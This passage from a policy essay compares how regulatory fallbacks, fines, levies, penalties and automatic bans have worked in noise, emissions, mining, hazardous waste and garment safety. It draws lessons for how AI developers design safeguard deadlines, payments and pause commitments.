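| Biodiversity | The permitting authority, often on the developer's evidence | The damage is unavoidable, often with no agreed test | Usually the public, before the permit |
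| Forced labor | The company | Nothing | The government, through the courts, if a company doesn't publish a proper statement |
| Corporate governance | The board | Its reasons for departing from the Code | Shareholders |

Only the noise and biodiversity rules require the primary duty to be infeasible before the fallback is allowed, and that condition proved weak in both. In the cost model, a firm did more to protect people if it could use the fallback only when the primary duty was truly expensive. OSHA's 2010 proposal would have imposed almost exactly that condition. The 1983 policy instead compared the cost of the primary duty with the cost of the fallback, so cheaper earplugs weakened the duty to reduce noise.

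Under the Commission's 1984 decision, once an employer had produced evidence of what controls would cost, OSHA also had to prove that their benefits justified the expense compared with other methods. A rule requiring the employer to prove that it couldn't quiet the machine would place the burden of proof on the party that knows the costs best.

Explanations raise a different problem, because their value depends on whether the people who read them can act on them. The Corporate Governance Code is mainly meant to protect shareholders, who can vote or sell their shares. A person doing forced labor at the far end of a supply chain will almost certainly never read the company's statement, and could do nothing about it anyway. Someone else has to read it and act on that person's behalf, but section 54 doesn't require anyone to do so.

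AI developers' policies contain both kinds of fallback. A developer that admits only vetted users because its filters aren't ready usually also decides whether that substitute is good enough. The experience with earplugs suggests testing a substitute under real conditions and measuring how often people switch it off or use it wrongly. If a filter covers only 90% of a model's traffic, about a tenth of dangerous requests get past it, even if it catches all the others. The true share could be much higher because attackers look for the gap, a problem that doesn't arise with earplugs.

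Anthropic's Risk Reports resemble "comply or explain". They have some demanding readers and must contain more substance than a modern slavery statement. But the people exposed to the risk have no vote, and Anthropic doesn't have to show that a stronger safeguard was infeasible before explaining why it went ahead without one. It could borrow from the British guidance by giving a date for each missing safeguard, so that it would have to explain any delay in the next report.

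## What happens when a firm may pay instead?

If paying ends the obligation, firms tend to compare the payment with the cost of complying and choose whichever is cheaper. Some European carmakers paid American fuel economy penalties for decades, and many German employers pay a monthly levy instead of filling their quota of jobs for disabled people. Power plants in the US acid rain program almost never chose to pay, because a plant that paid still had to make up its shortfall in emission allowances.

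### Prices and sanctions

The legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguished prices from sanctions in his 1984 article "Prices and Sanctions" (summarized in the magazine *Regulation* in 1985 under the heading "The Carrot and the Stick"). A price is money due for doing something permitted, such as parking at a meter, and a sanction is a penalty for doing something forbidden, such as blocking a fire hydrant.

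People respond differently to prices and sanctions. With a price, doing a little more of the activity costs a little more money, so many people are close to indifferent and a small change in the price affects what they do. With a sanction, the cost jumps as soon as someone crosses the line. Most people stay well clear of the line, so moving it affects them more than moderately changing the penalty.

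It isn't always obvious whether a law imposes a price or a sanction. Cooter suggested looking at what the amount depends on. A price usually varies with the harm and not with the payer's state of mind, whereas a sanction is often higher for people who broke the rule on purpose.

He also proposed that if officials can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is best, they should set a price and let people decide. If they know what correct behavior looks like but can't measure the harm in each case, they should use a sanction.

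In the terms used earlier for Anthropic's "or", a firm that pays a price has complied by choosing an alternative, while a firm that pays a sanction has broken the rule. But the people who pay may see the payment differently from the people who wrote the rule.

### The day-care fine

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. Then six randomly chosen centers announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were ten or more minutes late. At the start of week 17, they dropped the fine without explanation.

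The fine was small but not trivial. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and a parking fine was 75. These are the average numbers of late pick-ups per center each week, calculated from the published data:

| | Weeks 1–4: no fine | Weeks 5–16: fine in six centers | Weeks 17–20: fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers that introduced the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers that never had one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

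Late pick-ups roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not rule out either.

One explanation is that the fine gave parents information. Their contract stated the closing time but not what would happen if they were late. They might have feared that the center would eventually expel their child. Once the center introduced a fine, they concluded that this was the worst it would do, and they had no reason to change their minds when the center removed the fine.

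The other explanation is that the fine changed the meaning of being late. Parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness that they shouldn't abuse, but now they saw it as a service they could buy. This explains why lateness increased more easily than it explains why lateness stayed high after the fine ended. For that, Gneezy and Rustichini had to suppose that parents kept treating the extra time as a service even when it was free.

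Later evidence suggests the result depends on the circumstances. When online survey respondents imagined themselves as day-care parents, a fine made them less likely to be late, and they returned to their earlier behavior when it ended. These choices were hypothetical, but a real fine has also worked. The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centers in 2013, and late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96 (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014, *La construction d'une sanction*).

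The French fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude the child as a last resort. Parents had helped to design the fine, and the town justified it by pointing to the trouble that lateness caused staff. Any of these differences from Haifa might explain the result, and there was no comparison group without a fine. The threat of exclusion fits the information explanation particularly well, because parents could tell from it that the fine was not the worst that could happen.

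### Levies for unfilled jobs

Many countries require larger employers to reserve a share of their jobs for disabled people and to pay a levy for each reserved job they leave unfilled. Austria requires one such job for every 25 nondisabled workers, so a firm that employs no disabled people owes the levy once it has 25 nondisabled workers.

Lalive, Wuellrich and Zweimüller (2013), in *Do Financial Incentives Affect Firms' Demand For Disabled Workers?*, used this threshold to measure the levy's effect. Firms just below and just above it should be alike in most other ways, so a jump in disabled employment at 25 is probably due to the levy. They found that firms at the threshold employed 12 percent more disabled workers than they would have without the levy, or roughly 37 per 100 firms instead of 33.

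Some firms stayed below 25 nondisabled workers to avoid the levy. If these were the firms most reluctant to hire disabled people, comparing firms just above and below the threshold would overstate the levy's effect. Even under the most pessimistic assumption about this bias, Lalive and colleagues found that the levy increased disabled employment. They also found that a higher levy increased it further, and that the effect was stronger in low-wage firms, where the same levy is larger relative to a worker's pay.

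An earlier version of the study, *Do Financial Incentives for Firms Promote Employment of Disabled Workers?* (2009), helps explain why the effect was modest. The levy was around €150 a month per unfilled place in early 2001. Firms also could not all have met the quota, because it required 4 percent and registered disabled people made up only about 2 percent of the workforce. In the draft's estimates, about half of the extra employment came from people who already worked for the firm when they obtained disabled status, and only 8 percent came from people who had been out of work. The levy therefore seems to have helped disabled workers keep or change jobs much more than it helped unemployed disabled people find work.

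Germany's quota is 5 percent for employers with at least 60 jobs and lower for those with 20 to 59. In *Zunehmende Arbeitslosigkeit trifft schwerbehinderte Menschen besonders hart* (2026), the German trade union federation DGB reports that disabled people held 4.2 percent of jobs at private employers with 60 or more staff in 2024, down from 4.4 percent in 2017. The figure for public employers was 6.1 percent. Almost a quarter of all employers covered had no disabled workers.

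Most larger firms do part of what the quota requires. According to iwd's *Ausgleichabgabe* (2024), 29 percent of firms with at least 60 staff met it in full in 2021, and another 65 percent employed some disabled people but too few. Employers in the state of North Rhine-Westphalia left about 65,300 required places unfilled in 2023, but the Bundesagentur für Arbeit (2025), the federal employment agency, counted about 68,600 places that other employers had filled beyond their own quotas, so the state's employers together slightly exceeded the total required. The economic case for letting firms pay is that those that find the duty easy do more, and those that find it hard contribute money.

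Under section 160 of Germany's social code, reproduced in the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *§ 160 SGB IX Ausgleichsabgabe* (2023), paying the levy does not cancel the duty to employ disabled people. But an employer that leaves a job unfilled this year doesn't have to fill two next year. It only owes the levy again, so in practice it can pay indefinitely.

A reform in 2024 made the system work more like a price. Until then, the authorities could also fine an employer up to €10,000 for deliberately or negligently failing to fill its quota. The reform abolished that fine and doubled the levy's top rate, from €360 to €720 a month per unfilled place, for larger employers with no disabled workers. Indexation has since raised that rate to €815.

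The DGB credits the higher levy with increasing the employment of disabled workers. In 2024 their number at the employers covered grew by 1.5 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for employment as a whole. Their share rose from 2.9 to 3.0 percent in firms with 20 to 39 staff and from 3.2 to 3.3 percent in firms with 40 to 59. The employers' federation BDA had argued in *Vielfalt fördern* that the new rate would not promote employment.

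The evidence for the DGB's view is weak. As iwd explains, the smallest firms paid only €70 a month more per unfilled place, and the next group paid €165 more. The levy went up most for firms with 60 or more staff, where the share of disabled workers didn't change. The DGB replies, in effect, that small firms are more likely to employ no disabled people and so to face the new rates. But *Arbeitsmarktsituation schwerbehinderter Menschen 2025* (Klaus and Deyerler, 2026) reports that employment grew fastest among disabled workers over 55 and fell slightly among those aged 25 to 54. Some of the increase may therefore come from existing employees becoming disabled as the workforce ages.

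### Emissions: paying and still owing

Under the US acid rain program, which began in 1995, a power plant needs an allowance for each ton of sulfur dioxide it emits. A plant without enough allowances pays a penalty for each excess ton. Congress set the penalty at $2,000 per ton in 1990 and indexed it to inflation. The government also deducts the missing allowances from the plant's supply for the next year.

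Allowances mostly cost less than $250 in the program's first eight years, so a plant that fell short would have paid roughly ten times the price of an allowance and then given up the allowance too. Nearly all plants complied each year, and in many years all did. Monitors in the smokestacks measured emissions continuously, so a shortfall was hard to deny.

The European Union's emissions trading system has a similar rule for carbon dioxide. The penalty for each ton not covered by allowances was €40 from 2005 to 2007 and €100 from 2008, and the EU has indexed it to consumer prices since 2013. A company that pays must still surrender the missing allowances, and its government publishes the company's name. Companies responsible for about 99 percent of covered emissions surrender enough allowances on time.

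The continuing duty became especially important in February 2023, when the price of an allowance briefly passed €100. Suppose an allowance costs €105 and the penalty is €100. If paying the penalty ended the duty, every company would save €5 a ton by paying it instead of buying the allowance. Because the company still owes the allowance, it pays €205 in total. A penalty added to the original duty can be lower than the cost of complying, as long as it exceeds what the company gains by waiting.

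### Renewable power and fuel economy: paying and owing nothing more

Many US states require electricity suppliers to obtain a share of their power from renewable sources. A supplier shows this by holding certificates, one for each megawatt-hour. In several states, a supplier with too few certificates can make an "alternative compliance payment" instead and owes nothing more. Like the safety valve for pollution permits, the payment caps the price of certificates.

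In Massachusetts, the payment that suppliers could make instead of buying certificates from new renewable sources started at $50 per megawatt-hour in 2003 and rose with inflation to about $70. In the early years, when few plants were running, suppliers met a substantial part of their obligation by paying. The money goes to clean energy projects in the state, so a payment still partly serves the rule's purpose. To limit costs to customers, Massachusetts later cut the payment in steps, to $40 from 2023, and stopped raising it with inflation. The cut also lowered the most that wind and solar developers could expect to earn from a certificate.

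American fuel economy law shows how inflation can erode a payment over decades. In 1975 Congress set a penalty of $5 per car for each tenth of a mile per gallon by which a carmaker's fleet missed the standard. The penalty rose to $5.50 in 1997 and stayed there through model year 2018, by which time inflation had reduced it to about a quarter of its original value. At that rate, a carmaker that missed the standard by two miles per gallon owed $110 a car, which is very little compared with the price of an expensive car.

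BMW, Mercedes-Benz and other European luxury carmakers paid repeatedly. American carmakers avoided paying for decades, partly because they worried that shareholders would sue them for breaking the law. Some companies thus treated the penalty as a price and others as a sanction. This distinction later faded. After years of delay and litigation, the penalty rose to $14 starting with model year 2019. In 2023 it emerged that Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, and General Motors had paid a total of $363 million for earlier shortfalls, General Motors for the first time.

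In July 2025 Congress cut the penalty for missing fuel economy standards to zero but left the standards legally binding. The regulator then told carmakers that it would not seek penalties for model year 2022 or later.

The effect on trade in compliance credits was quick. Carmakers that beat the standard can sell credits to those that miss it, but there is little reason to buy them when a shortfall costs nothing. The electric carmaker Rivian cut its 2025 forecast for regulatory credit revenue from $300 million to $160 million. The effect on the cars themselves is harder to isolate, because Congress also ended tax credits for buyers of electric cars that September and the government has moved to loosen the standards.

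### Four features of a payment

These schemes differ mainly in how the payment compares with the cost of complying, whether the firm must still comply after paying, whether the payment keeps up with inflation, and who gets the money.

| Scheme | Payment compared with complying | Does the duty survive? | Indexed? | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haifa day-care fine | Less than an hour of babysitting | Parents seemed to think not | No | The center's owner |
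| German disability levy | Cheaper for many firms | Legally yes, but firms needn't make up past shortfalls | Yes | Mainly programs for disabled workers |
| US acid rain program | Usually many times higher | Yes | Yes | The US Treasury |
| EU emissions trading | Usually higher | Yes | Yes | National governments |
| Massachusetts renewable standard | Sets the maximum cost | No | Until 2021 | Clean energy projects |
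| US fuel economy penalty | Cheaper for some carmakers; zero since 2025 | No | Only in recent years | The US Treasury |

The first two features affect compliance most. If payment ends the duty, the payment has to exceed the cost of complying, and someone has to adjust it as that cost changes. If the duty survives and the shortfall carries over, the payment can work even when it is set less accurately. The German levy suggests that stating in law that the duty continues achieves little unless the shortfall carries over.

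Indexation keeps inflation from eroding a payment that nobody updates, but a legislature can still reduce the payment. An indexed fuel economy penalty would also have fallen behind the cost of meeting the standard if that cost had risen faster than prices in general.

Who receives the money affects what the payment achieves more than it affects whether firms choose to pay. In Haifa the owner collected the fine, and the teacher who stayed late got nothing extra. Germany must spend its levy mainly on jobs, training and support for severely disabled people, according to BIH's *Ausgleichsabgabe*, a guide from the offices that administer it. LVR's *Die Ausgleichsabgabe* (2024) describes two purposes: to motivate employers to hire disabled people and to even out costs between employers that do and those that don't. The levy can still even out costs if it fails to motivate hiring. But the recipients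 may come to depend on the income, which would disappear if every employer complied.

### Could an AI developer pay?

No major developer's frontier safety policy lets the company pay instead of having a safeguard ready. The closest was Anthropic's 2023 promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but the fallback was the pause, not a payment. Proposals involving payment have mostly concerned liability. In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil argued for compulsory insurance and for punitive damages when an AI system causes a limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. Both would put a cost on risky conduct in general, not on lacking a particular safeguard.

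A developer could tie a payment to a particular safeguard by posting a bond. It would deposit money with an independent body and forfeit the deposit if it released the model before the safeguard was ready. American coal companies have posted bonds since the late 1970s to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine. A regulator can estimate what restoring the land will cost and use a forfeited bond to pay for it. But if a model has already helped someone build a weapon, no one can use the forfeited money to undo that help.

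To deter an early release, the payment would have to exceed the developer's gain from it. Suppose a model would earn $50 million a week after costs, and its safeguards are eight weeks late. Releasing it immediately would bring in an extra $400 million, so forfeiting a $100 million bond would leave the developer $300 million ahead. A charge of more than $50 million a week would remove the gain. If the developer had only a one in four chance of being caught without the safeguards, the charge would have to be over $200 million a week. It might need to be higher if an early release would win customers from a rival.

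An escrow arrangement would avoid some of this guesswork, because nobody would need to forecast the revenue. An independent party would hold all revenue from the model until an auditor confirmed that the safeguards were ready, and the developer would forfeit that money. However, the developer would keep the customers it had won, and the arrangement wouldn't work for internal use, which may be very valuable without producing any revenue.

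Setting the payment according to the harm is much harder. If a missing safeguard adds a one in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected harm is $100 million. If it adds a one in 1,000 chance, the expected harm is $1 billion. Current tests, including the laboratory trial with novices, can't reliably distinguish between these two probabilities. It is easier to specify a reasonable safeguard than to measure the harm of lacking one, so Cooter's rule favors a sanction or a required stop over a price.

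*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) uses the term "liability rule" for an arrangement in which someone may take or destroy what another person is entitled to, without that person's consent, by paying a value that officials set. A developer that could pay to release an unprotected model would be buying the right to put the public at risk without the public's consent. If the developer also chose the amount, no official would have set the value.

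Payment also works best when one firm's extra effort makes up for another's shortfall. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever company emits it, so the damage depends on total emissions. Protection against misuse doesn't add up across companies, because an attacker can choose the least protected model. If one developer pays and leaves its filters off, better filters at another company do little to compensate.

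A payment would be easier to justify for a late report. A developer might owe $1 million for each week that a Risk Report is overdue. The money would go to independent testers, and the report would still be due. Anyone could check the date, and the amount would only have to exceed what the developer gains from the delay.

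## What happens when the fallback is severe and automatic?

Severe fallbacks have worked when they took effect automatically, or when those imposing them had little to lose. Between 1986 and 1990, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued five sets of hazardous waste rules on time, because missing a deadline would have cut factories off from legal disposal. Clothing brands in Bangladesh stopped buying from about a hundred factories that wouldn't make repairs. By contrast, American mine inspectors could impose repeated closures on dangerous mines only after a long series of decisions, and in 32 years they never did so successfully. These cases are among the closest counterparts to an AI developer's promise to pause.

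### Hazardous waste: a ban unless the regulator acted

In 1976 Congress told EPA to write rules for hazardous waste within 18 months, and the agency took more than three years. When Congress amended the law in November 1984, it left EPA much less freedom. The law journal article *The 1984 RCRA Amendments* observes that many of the new provisions read like an agency's regulations.

The amendments required EPA to set treatment standards for each group of wastes by a fixed date. Companies could then put waste in the ground only if they had treated it to the standard. If EPA missed the date, a ban known as a "hammer" took effect automatically. Companies then could not bury the waste, however well they had treated it, unless they proved that it would not escape.

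| Wastes | Deadline | If EPA set no standard | What EPA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | November 1986 | Ban | Issued the rule on time, but gave dioxins and some solvents two more years |
| Wastes that California already restricted | July 1987 | Ban | Issued the rule on time |
| First third of the other listed wastes | August 1988 | Limited disposal | Issued the rule on time, but for only some of the wastes |
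| Second third | June 1989 | Limited disposal | Issued the rule on time, but for only some of the wastes |
| Last third, and any left over | May 1990 | Ban | Issued the rule on time, with three more months to comply |

The middle two deadlines had a mild fallback, called a "soft hammer". A company could still bury an unregulated waste in a landfill with modern liners if it certified that it had looked for treatment and found no practical alternative. EPA set fewer standards under this fallback and left the rest until May 1990, when a full ban was due.

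EPA finished some of the rules with little time to spare. In a list by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, the last three rules took effect on their deadlines, but EPA published them 9 to 24 days later.

If EPA had missed its deadlines, the ban would have fallen on industry. Companies often gain when a regulator is late, but here they needed EPA to finish, because otherwise they would have had nowhere to send their waste. This gave EPA allies in meeting its deadlines. But the arrangement was also unfair to companies that had done nothing wrong. A law that halted the release of AI models until a regulator had written safety standards would have the same advantage and be unfair in the same way.

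The deadlines hurt the quality of the rules. *Waste-law amendments are taxing EPA's resources*, an article from 1985, described an agency already struggling with several deadlines at once. In 1989 a federal appeals court found that EPA had not adequately explained its approach in the first rule. In 1992 the same court struck down parts of the last rule, which had let companies dilute some wastes until they were no longer flammable or corrosive, even if toxic ingredients remained. EPA might have made these mistakes without the deadlines, but a regulator facing a ban has a strong reason to issue a rule that is just good enough to prevent it.

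In two other provisions, the party with the duty was also the one that suffered if the duty wasn't met. By November 1985, each operator of a hazardous waste land disposal site had to certify that it was monitoring groundwater and could pay for any damage. Sites whose operators didn't certify lost their temporary permission to operate, which happened to most of the sites in the country.

The other provision had no deadline. Since November 1984, the U.S. Code has banned putting bulk liquid hazardous waste in a salt dome, underground mine or cave. The ban applies until EPA has found the practice safe, set standards for such sites and issued a permit, so any delay by EPA could only prolong it.

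### Air quality: a backup that must be ready beforehand

The Clean Air Act requires states with polluted areas to write plans for meeting national air standards. Since 1990, each plan has also had to include contingency measures, which EPA (2024) describes as emissions controls that take effect if, for example, an area misses its deadline or falls behind schedule. These measures must start "without further action by the State" or by EPA. They supplement the state's existing controls, and the state must still revise its plan, so this fallback is a repair rather than a choice in the terms used earlier.

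States found it easier to list controls they already had. EPA accepted this for years, reasoning that it was better to clean the air sooner. In *Bahr v. EPA* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected a plan in which all of Arizona's contingency measures were already in force. The law refers to measures "to be undertaken" if something goes wrong, which the court read as excluding measures already taken. In *Sierra Club v. EPA* (2021), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, reached the same conclusion about EPA's national rules for ozone.

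California tried a different approach for the San Joaquin Valley, a farming region with some of the country's worst air. It proposed one new measure with a small effect and counted surplus reductions from existing controls toward the total. The Ninth Circuit rejected this in 2021 as an attempt to get around *Bahr*.

The law doesn't specify how much pollution the measures must prevent. EPA had long recommended about one year's worth of the progress an area needed to meet its deadline, but after the court decisions it recommended a smaller amount. If a plan cuts emissions from 100 tons a day to 60 over ten years, daily emissions fall by an average of 4 tons each year. Under the old method, the contingency measures should therefore save 4 tons a day. The new method takes that annual cut as a percentage of starting emissions, which is 4 percent, and applies it to the final 60 tons, so the measures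 should save 2.4 tons a day.

EPA also let states fall short of the lower target if they showed that nothing more was feasible. It approved three measures for the San Joaquin Valley on this basis in 2024. If the area missed its targets, it would tighten limits on wood burning, control more of the dust on open land, and require smog checks for cars from eight model years old instead of nine. These measures would cut fine particles enough, but not the nitrogen oxides that help form them.

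In August 2026 the court ruled against this exemption by two votes to one. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Committee for a Better Arvin v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), Congress mentioned feasibility in other parts of the Act but not in this one, and a state could use the exemption to escape the duty whenever it liked. The court didn't decide whether the lower target was lawful. It left the three measures in place while EPA reconsiders, because the valley would otherwise have had none.

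The dissenting judge, Daniel Bress, thought the majority had misunderstood what the measures were for. He compared them to a splint that holds a bone in place until surgery. EPA expects them to be running within 60 days and to reduce emissions within a year or two. California had considered requiring filters on restaurant charbroilers, but the two places that already required them, New York City and the San Francisco Bay Area, couldn't identify any that anyone had installed. The agency for the Los Angeles area told the court that even eliminating all nitrogen oxides from manufacturing and industry there would fall slightly short of its target.

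Bress makes a good case that a measure nobody can carry out in time is not a backup. But the exemption had the same weakness as the noise rules, because it lowered the requirement for the party that said it could do no more. The ruling, though, may lead a state to hold back a useful control so that it has a contingency measure to offer, and people breathe dirtier air in the meantime.

A state that fails to produce an acceptable plan faces automatic sanctions. Eighteen months after EPA rejects the plan, a company that wants to build or expand a major source of pollution must eliminate two tons of existing emissions for every ton it adds. Six months later, the area loses federal highway money, and EPA can then extend the sanctions to the whole state.

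EPA has started this clock many times since 1990 but has withheld highway money in only a handful of cases. States usually submit something before the money stops. After a rejection in late 2021, California submitted its San Joaquin measures in June 2023, just as the first sanction was due. EPA can also suspend the sanctions before it finally approves the new plan. EPA's *Interim Final Determination To Stay or Defer Sanctions* did this for the valley's ozone plan after the agency found that California had corrected the fault.

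The threat therefore seems to get plans submitted, but it has done less to make them good. EPA rejected or proposed to reject the valley's contingency measures for fine particles in 2011, 2015 and 2021. Local groups did more than the threat to bring about action. After the 2021 rejection, they sued EPA to make it write its own measures for the valley, and EPA agreed. The agency then proposed two measures nearly identical to California's.

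### Mines: a closure power that inspectors didn't use

In March 1976, explosions at the Scotia coal mine in Kentucky killed 23 miners and three inspectors. Inspectors had repeatedly cited the mine for serious violations. Each time, the operator fixed the problem and later let it happen again.

Congress responded to this habit in 1977 by letting the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) notify a mine that it has a "pattern of violations". After that, whenever an inspector finds a violation that could contribute significantly to a serious injury or illness, the inspector must order everyone out of the affected area except the people fixing the violation. The status ends if inspectors issue no such order for 90 days or find no such violation when they inspect the whole mine.

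The closures are nearly automatic once a mine has this status, but the decision to give a mine the status was not automatic. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations Authority* (2010) explains why. MSHA took nearly 13 years to write the rules, finishing in 1990, and added two restrictions that Congress had not asked for. It could count only violations that were legally final, and it had to warn a mine and give it time to improve before issuing a notice.

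Labor representatives opposed the first restriction, and some commenters on the rule warned that operators would challenge every serious citation to keep it from becoming final. The second restriction rewarded paperwork, because a mine that submitted an improvement plan got up to 90 days from the submission date before MSHA completed its next inspection, while a mine that submitted nothing got 60 days from the warning. Some plans were a single page, and MSHA never checked whether operators carried them out.

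For the next 17 years, district offices made their own judgments and put no mine on the status. MSHA introduced a standard computer screening in 2007. These are the results of the five rounds up to 2009:

- 89 mines met the criteria.
- 68 received a warning.
- 9 improved too little, and district managers recommended giving them the status.
- 1 received a notice, in 2008, but MSHA never enforced it because a review commission changed some of the violations behind it.

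Ten of the 21 mines that got no warning were left out because managers had limited how many mines each office could select. Monitoring a mine took a lot of time, and MSHA didn't think it had enough staff. At the next stage, the department's lawyers reviewed the citations because they expected operators to challenge them. Three of the nine recommendations failed after these reviews led MSHA to downgrade violations. In two other cases, a senior official decided against a notice for reasons such as the mine's training and safety audits.

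On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. MSHA then discovered that a programming error had left the mine off its latest list. The mine would otherwise have received only a warning, so it's unclear whether the system would have prevented the disaster even if it had worked as designed.

### What changed at the mines after 2010

MSHA put the first two mines on pattern-of-violations status in 2011, under the old rule. *Pattern of Violations* (2013) then allowed the agency to count violations that an operator was still contesting, and to act without first giving a warning. MSHA publishes the criteria, which include at least 50 serious violations, and operators can check online each month whether their mines meet them.

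Many mine operators wanted to keep the warning, and some evidence supported them. Of the warned mines that stayed open, 94 percent had cut their rate of serious violations by at least 30 percent by the next evaluation, and 77 percent had reached the national average for similar mines or better. But 21 percent of all the mines that received warnings got bad enough within about two years to warrant another. The good results may also exaggerate the warning's effect, because MSHA selected mines when their records were unusually bad, and some would probably have improved anyway.

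The same caution applies to the agency's figures for the reforms. The Department of Labor's *MSHA chief: Pattern of violations reforms have made mines safer* (2014) reports that serious violations fell by 62 percent at mines that had received a warning or notice since 2010, and injuries that caused lost work time fell by 48 percent. Using the same criteria, MSHA identified 51 mines for review in 2010 and 12 in 2014. But it had also stepped up surprise inspections of problem mines, so the status may not explain all of the improvement. Claims Journal's *MSHA Reports No Mines Eligible for a Pattern of Violations Notice* (2016) reports that serious violations fell by 54 percent between 2010 and 2016 at the 200 mines that had the most.

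Seven mines had received the status by October 2014. The next two were in Louisiana, a Morton Salt mine in December 2022 and an alumina plant in July 2023. The salt mine kept the status until 2025, when the Department of Labor released it after "significant and sustained improvements". MSHA can still decline to act when a mine meets the criteria. In 2024 a West Virginia coal mine met them, but the Department of Labor announced that MSHA had considered mitigating circumstances and decided that a notice was not warranted.

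No mine has received a pattern of violations notice since 2023. Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Issues No Pattern of Violations Notices in Annual Screening* (2026) reports that none of the 12,000 US mines met the criteria in the year to September 2026. Operators may now be watching their records and staying below the limits, as the rule intended. Weaker inspection would produce the same result, because the trigger counts only violations that inspectors record.

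There are reasons to take that second explanation seriously. *Who Pays the Price?* (Perkins, Shelton and Kuhnline, 2026), a report from groups that campaign for miners, describes understaffing and funding cuts at MSHA. *Mining watchdog restricts public access to inspection data* (DiGiacomo-Rapp and Northey, 2026) reported that the agency had stopped publishing data on its inspections of repeat violators. That makes it harder for outsiders to find out which explanation is right.

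### Garment factories: losing the customer

On April 24, 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, international clothing brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories.

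Independent engineers inspected each factory, published what they found and set deadlines for repairs. The brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, for instance through loans or better prices. If a supplier refused to cooperate, its customers had to warn it and, if that failed, stop buying from it. The Accord later applied this rule to all its members, so a factory that one brand dropped could not simply sell to another.

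The brands were bound too. A union could take a complaint about a brand to a committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives, and then to binding arbitration. In 2016 two international union federations brought cases against two brands, accusing them of failing to make suppliers carry out repairs on time and failing to help pay for the repairs. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at more than 150 factories.

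By May 2018, when the first Accord expired, factories had fixed about 85 percent of the hazards from the initial inspections, and brands had cut off around a hundred factories. The share of hazards fixed later passed 90 percent. This repair rate is better evidence than the falling violations at mines, because engineers checked specific repairs, such as a new fire door or a strengthened column. However, most factories missed their original deadlines, and expensive items such as fire alarm systems took the longest.

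Factory owners complained that brands in the Accord demanded costly repairs while pushing for lower prices. Workers could lose their jobs when brands dropped a factory for neglecting their safety. The Accord didn't cover wages or many small subcontractors. Bangladesh's government and factory owners resented foreign control over the industry. After a long court dispute, a Bangladeshi body took over the inspections in 2020, and its board included factory owners as well as brands and unions. Some labor groups feared this would make it harder to cut off a factory.

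### Why some fallbacks took effect and others didn't

An unused fallback may be a success or a failure. The final ban on hazardous waste never took full effect because EPA issued the rules. MSHA did not use its power even though 89 mines met the criteria. To tell the difference, outsiders need to know how often the trigger occurred and how often the fallback followed.

| Fallback | Trigger | Decision needed after the trigger | Who outside could force it | Who bore the cost |
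|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste ban | A date in the law | None | Nobody needed to | Industry |
| Air contingency measures | A missed target or deadline | None, once EPA finds that the area missed it | Residents, by suing | Local people and businesses |
| Highway sanctions | A rejected plan and a further 24 months | None, but EPA can suspend them | Residents, in part | The state |
| Mine status before 2013 | A count of legally final violations | Several | Nobody | The mine, and MSHA's staff |
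| Bangladesh Accord | A supplier's refusal to make repairs | Warnings, then a decision | Unions, through arbitration | The supplier and its workers |

A date is the best trigger because no one can plausibly deny that it has arrived, whereas a firm that judges its own test results can deny that it has reached a threshold. Counting violations is nearly as objective, but the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) let mine operators delay the count by contesting violations.

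The Accord shows that a fallback needn't be fully automatic. Its members had to decide to drop a supplier, just as MSHA had to decide to issue a notice, yet they dropped suppliers about a hundred times. Two differences probably explain this. A brand could move its orders to another factory fairly cheaply, whereas MSHA had to find inspectors to monitor the mine and lawyers to defend the decision. Unions could also take a reluctant brand to arbitration, while miners couldn't force MSHA to issue a notice.

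Severity also mattered less than whether the enforcer could impose the penalty in pieces. The salt mine kept operating for more than two years on pattern status, and MSHA could close one dangerous area at a time. Cutting a whole region's highway money is a much larger step, and it harms people who had no part in writing the plan. That may be why EPA has often accepted a late correction instead.

In the air quality case, preparation made the biggest difference. California's smog checks could start quickly because the legislature had already authorized them, whereas the charbroiler filters were little more than an idea. A developer that promises to pause should likewise know beforehand which training runs it would stop, who can stop them, and how it would keep serving customers with an older model. It could practice pausing, as offices hold fire drills.

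The rule from *Bahr* would also be useful for AI policies. A developer might promise additional monitoring if its filters are late, but if it already monitors every conversation, it has promised nothing new. A policy could require the fallback to use measures not already in place. Developers might then hold back good safeguards to have something in reserve, which is the problem Judge Bress identified. One way to prevent this is to make the fallback a restriction on use, such as closing a model to new customers, because a developer gains no safety by holding that back.

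Pattern status also suggests a way to fix a problem with Anthropic's "or", which lets a company report ten deviations from its described safeguards without breaking its promise. After a set number of noteworthy deviations in a year, each further one could lead to the affected product being suspended until the company restored the safeguard. The arrangement would end once an outside inspection found no deviations. The penalty would be small enough to impose, and the company could not avoid it by fixing each fault and then letting it return.

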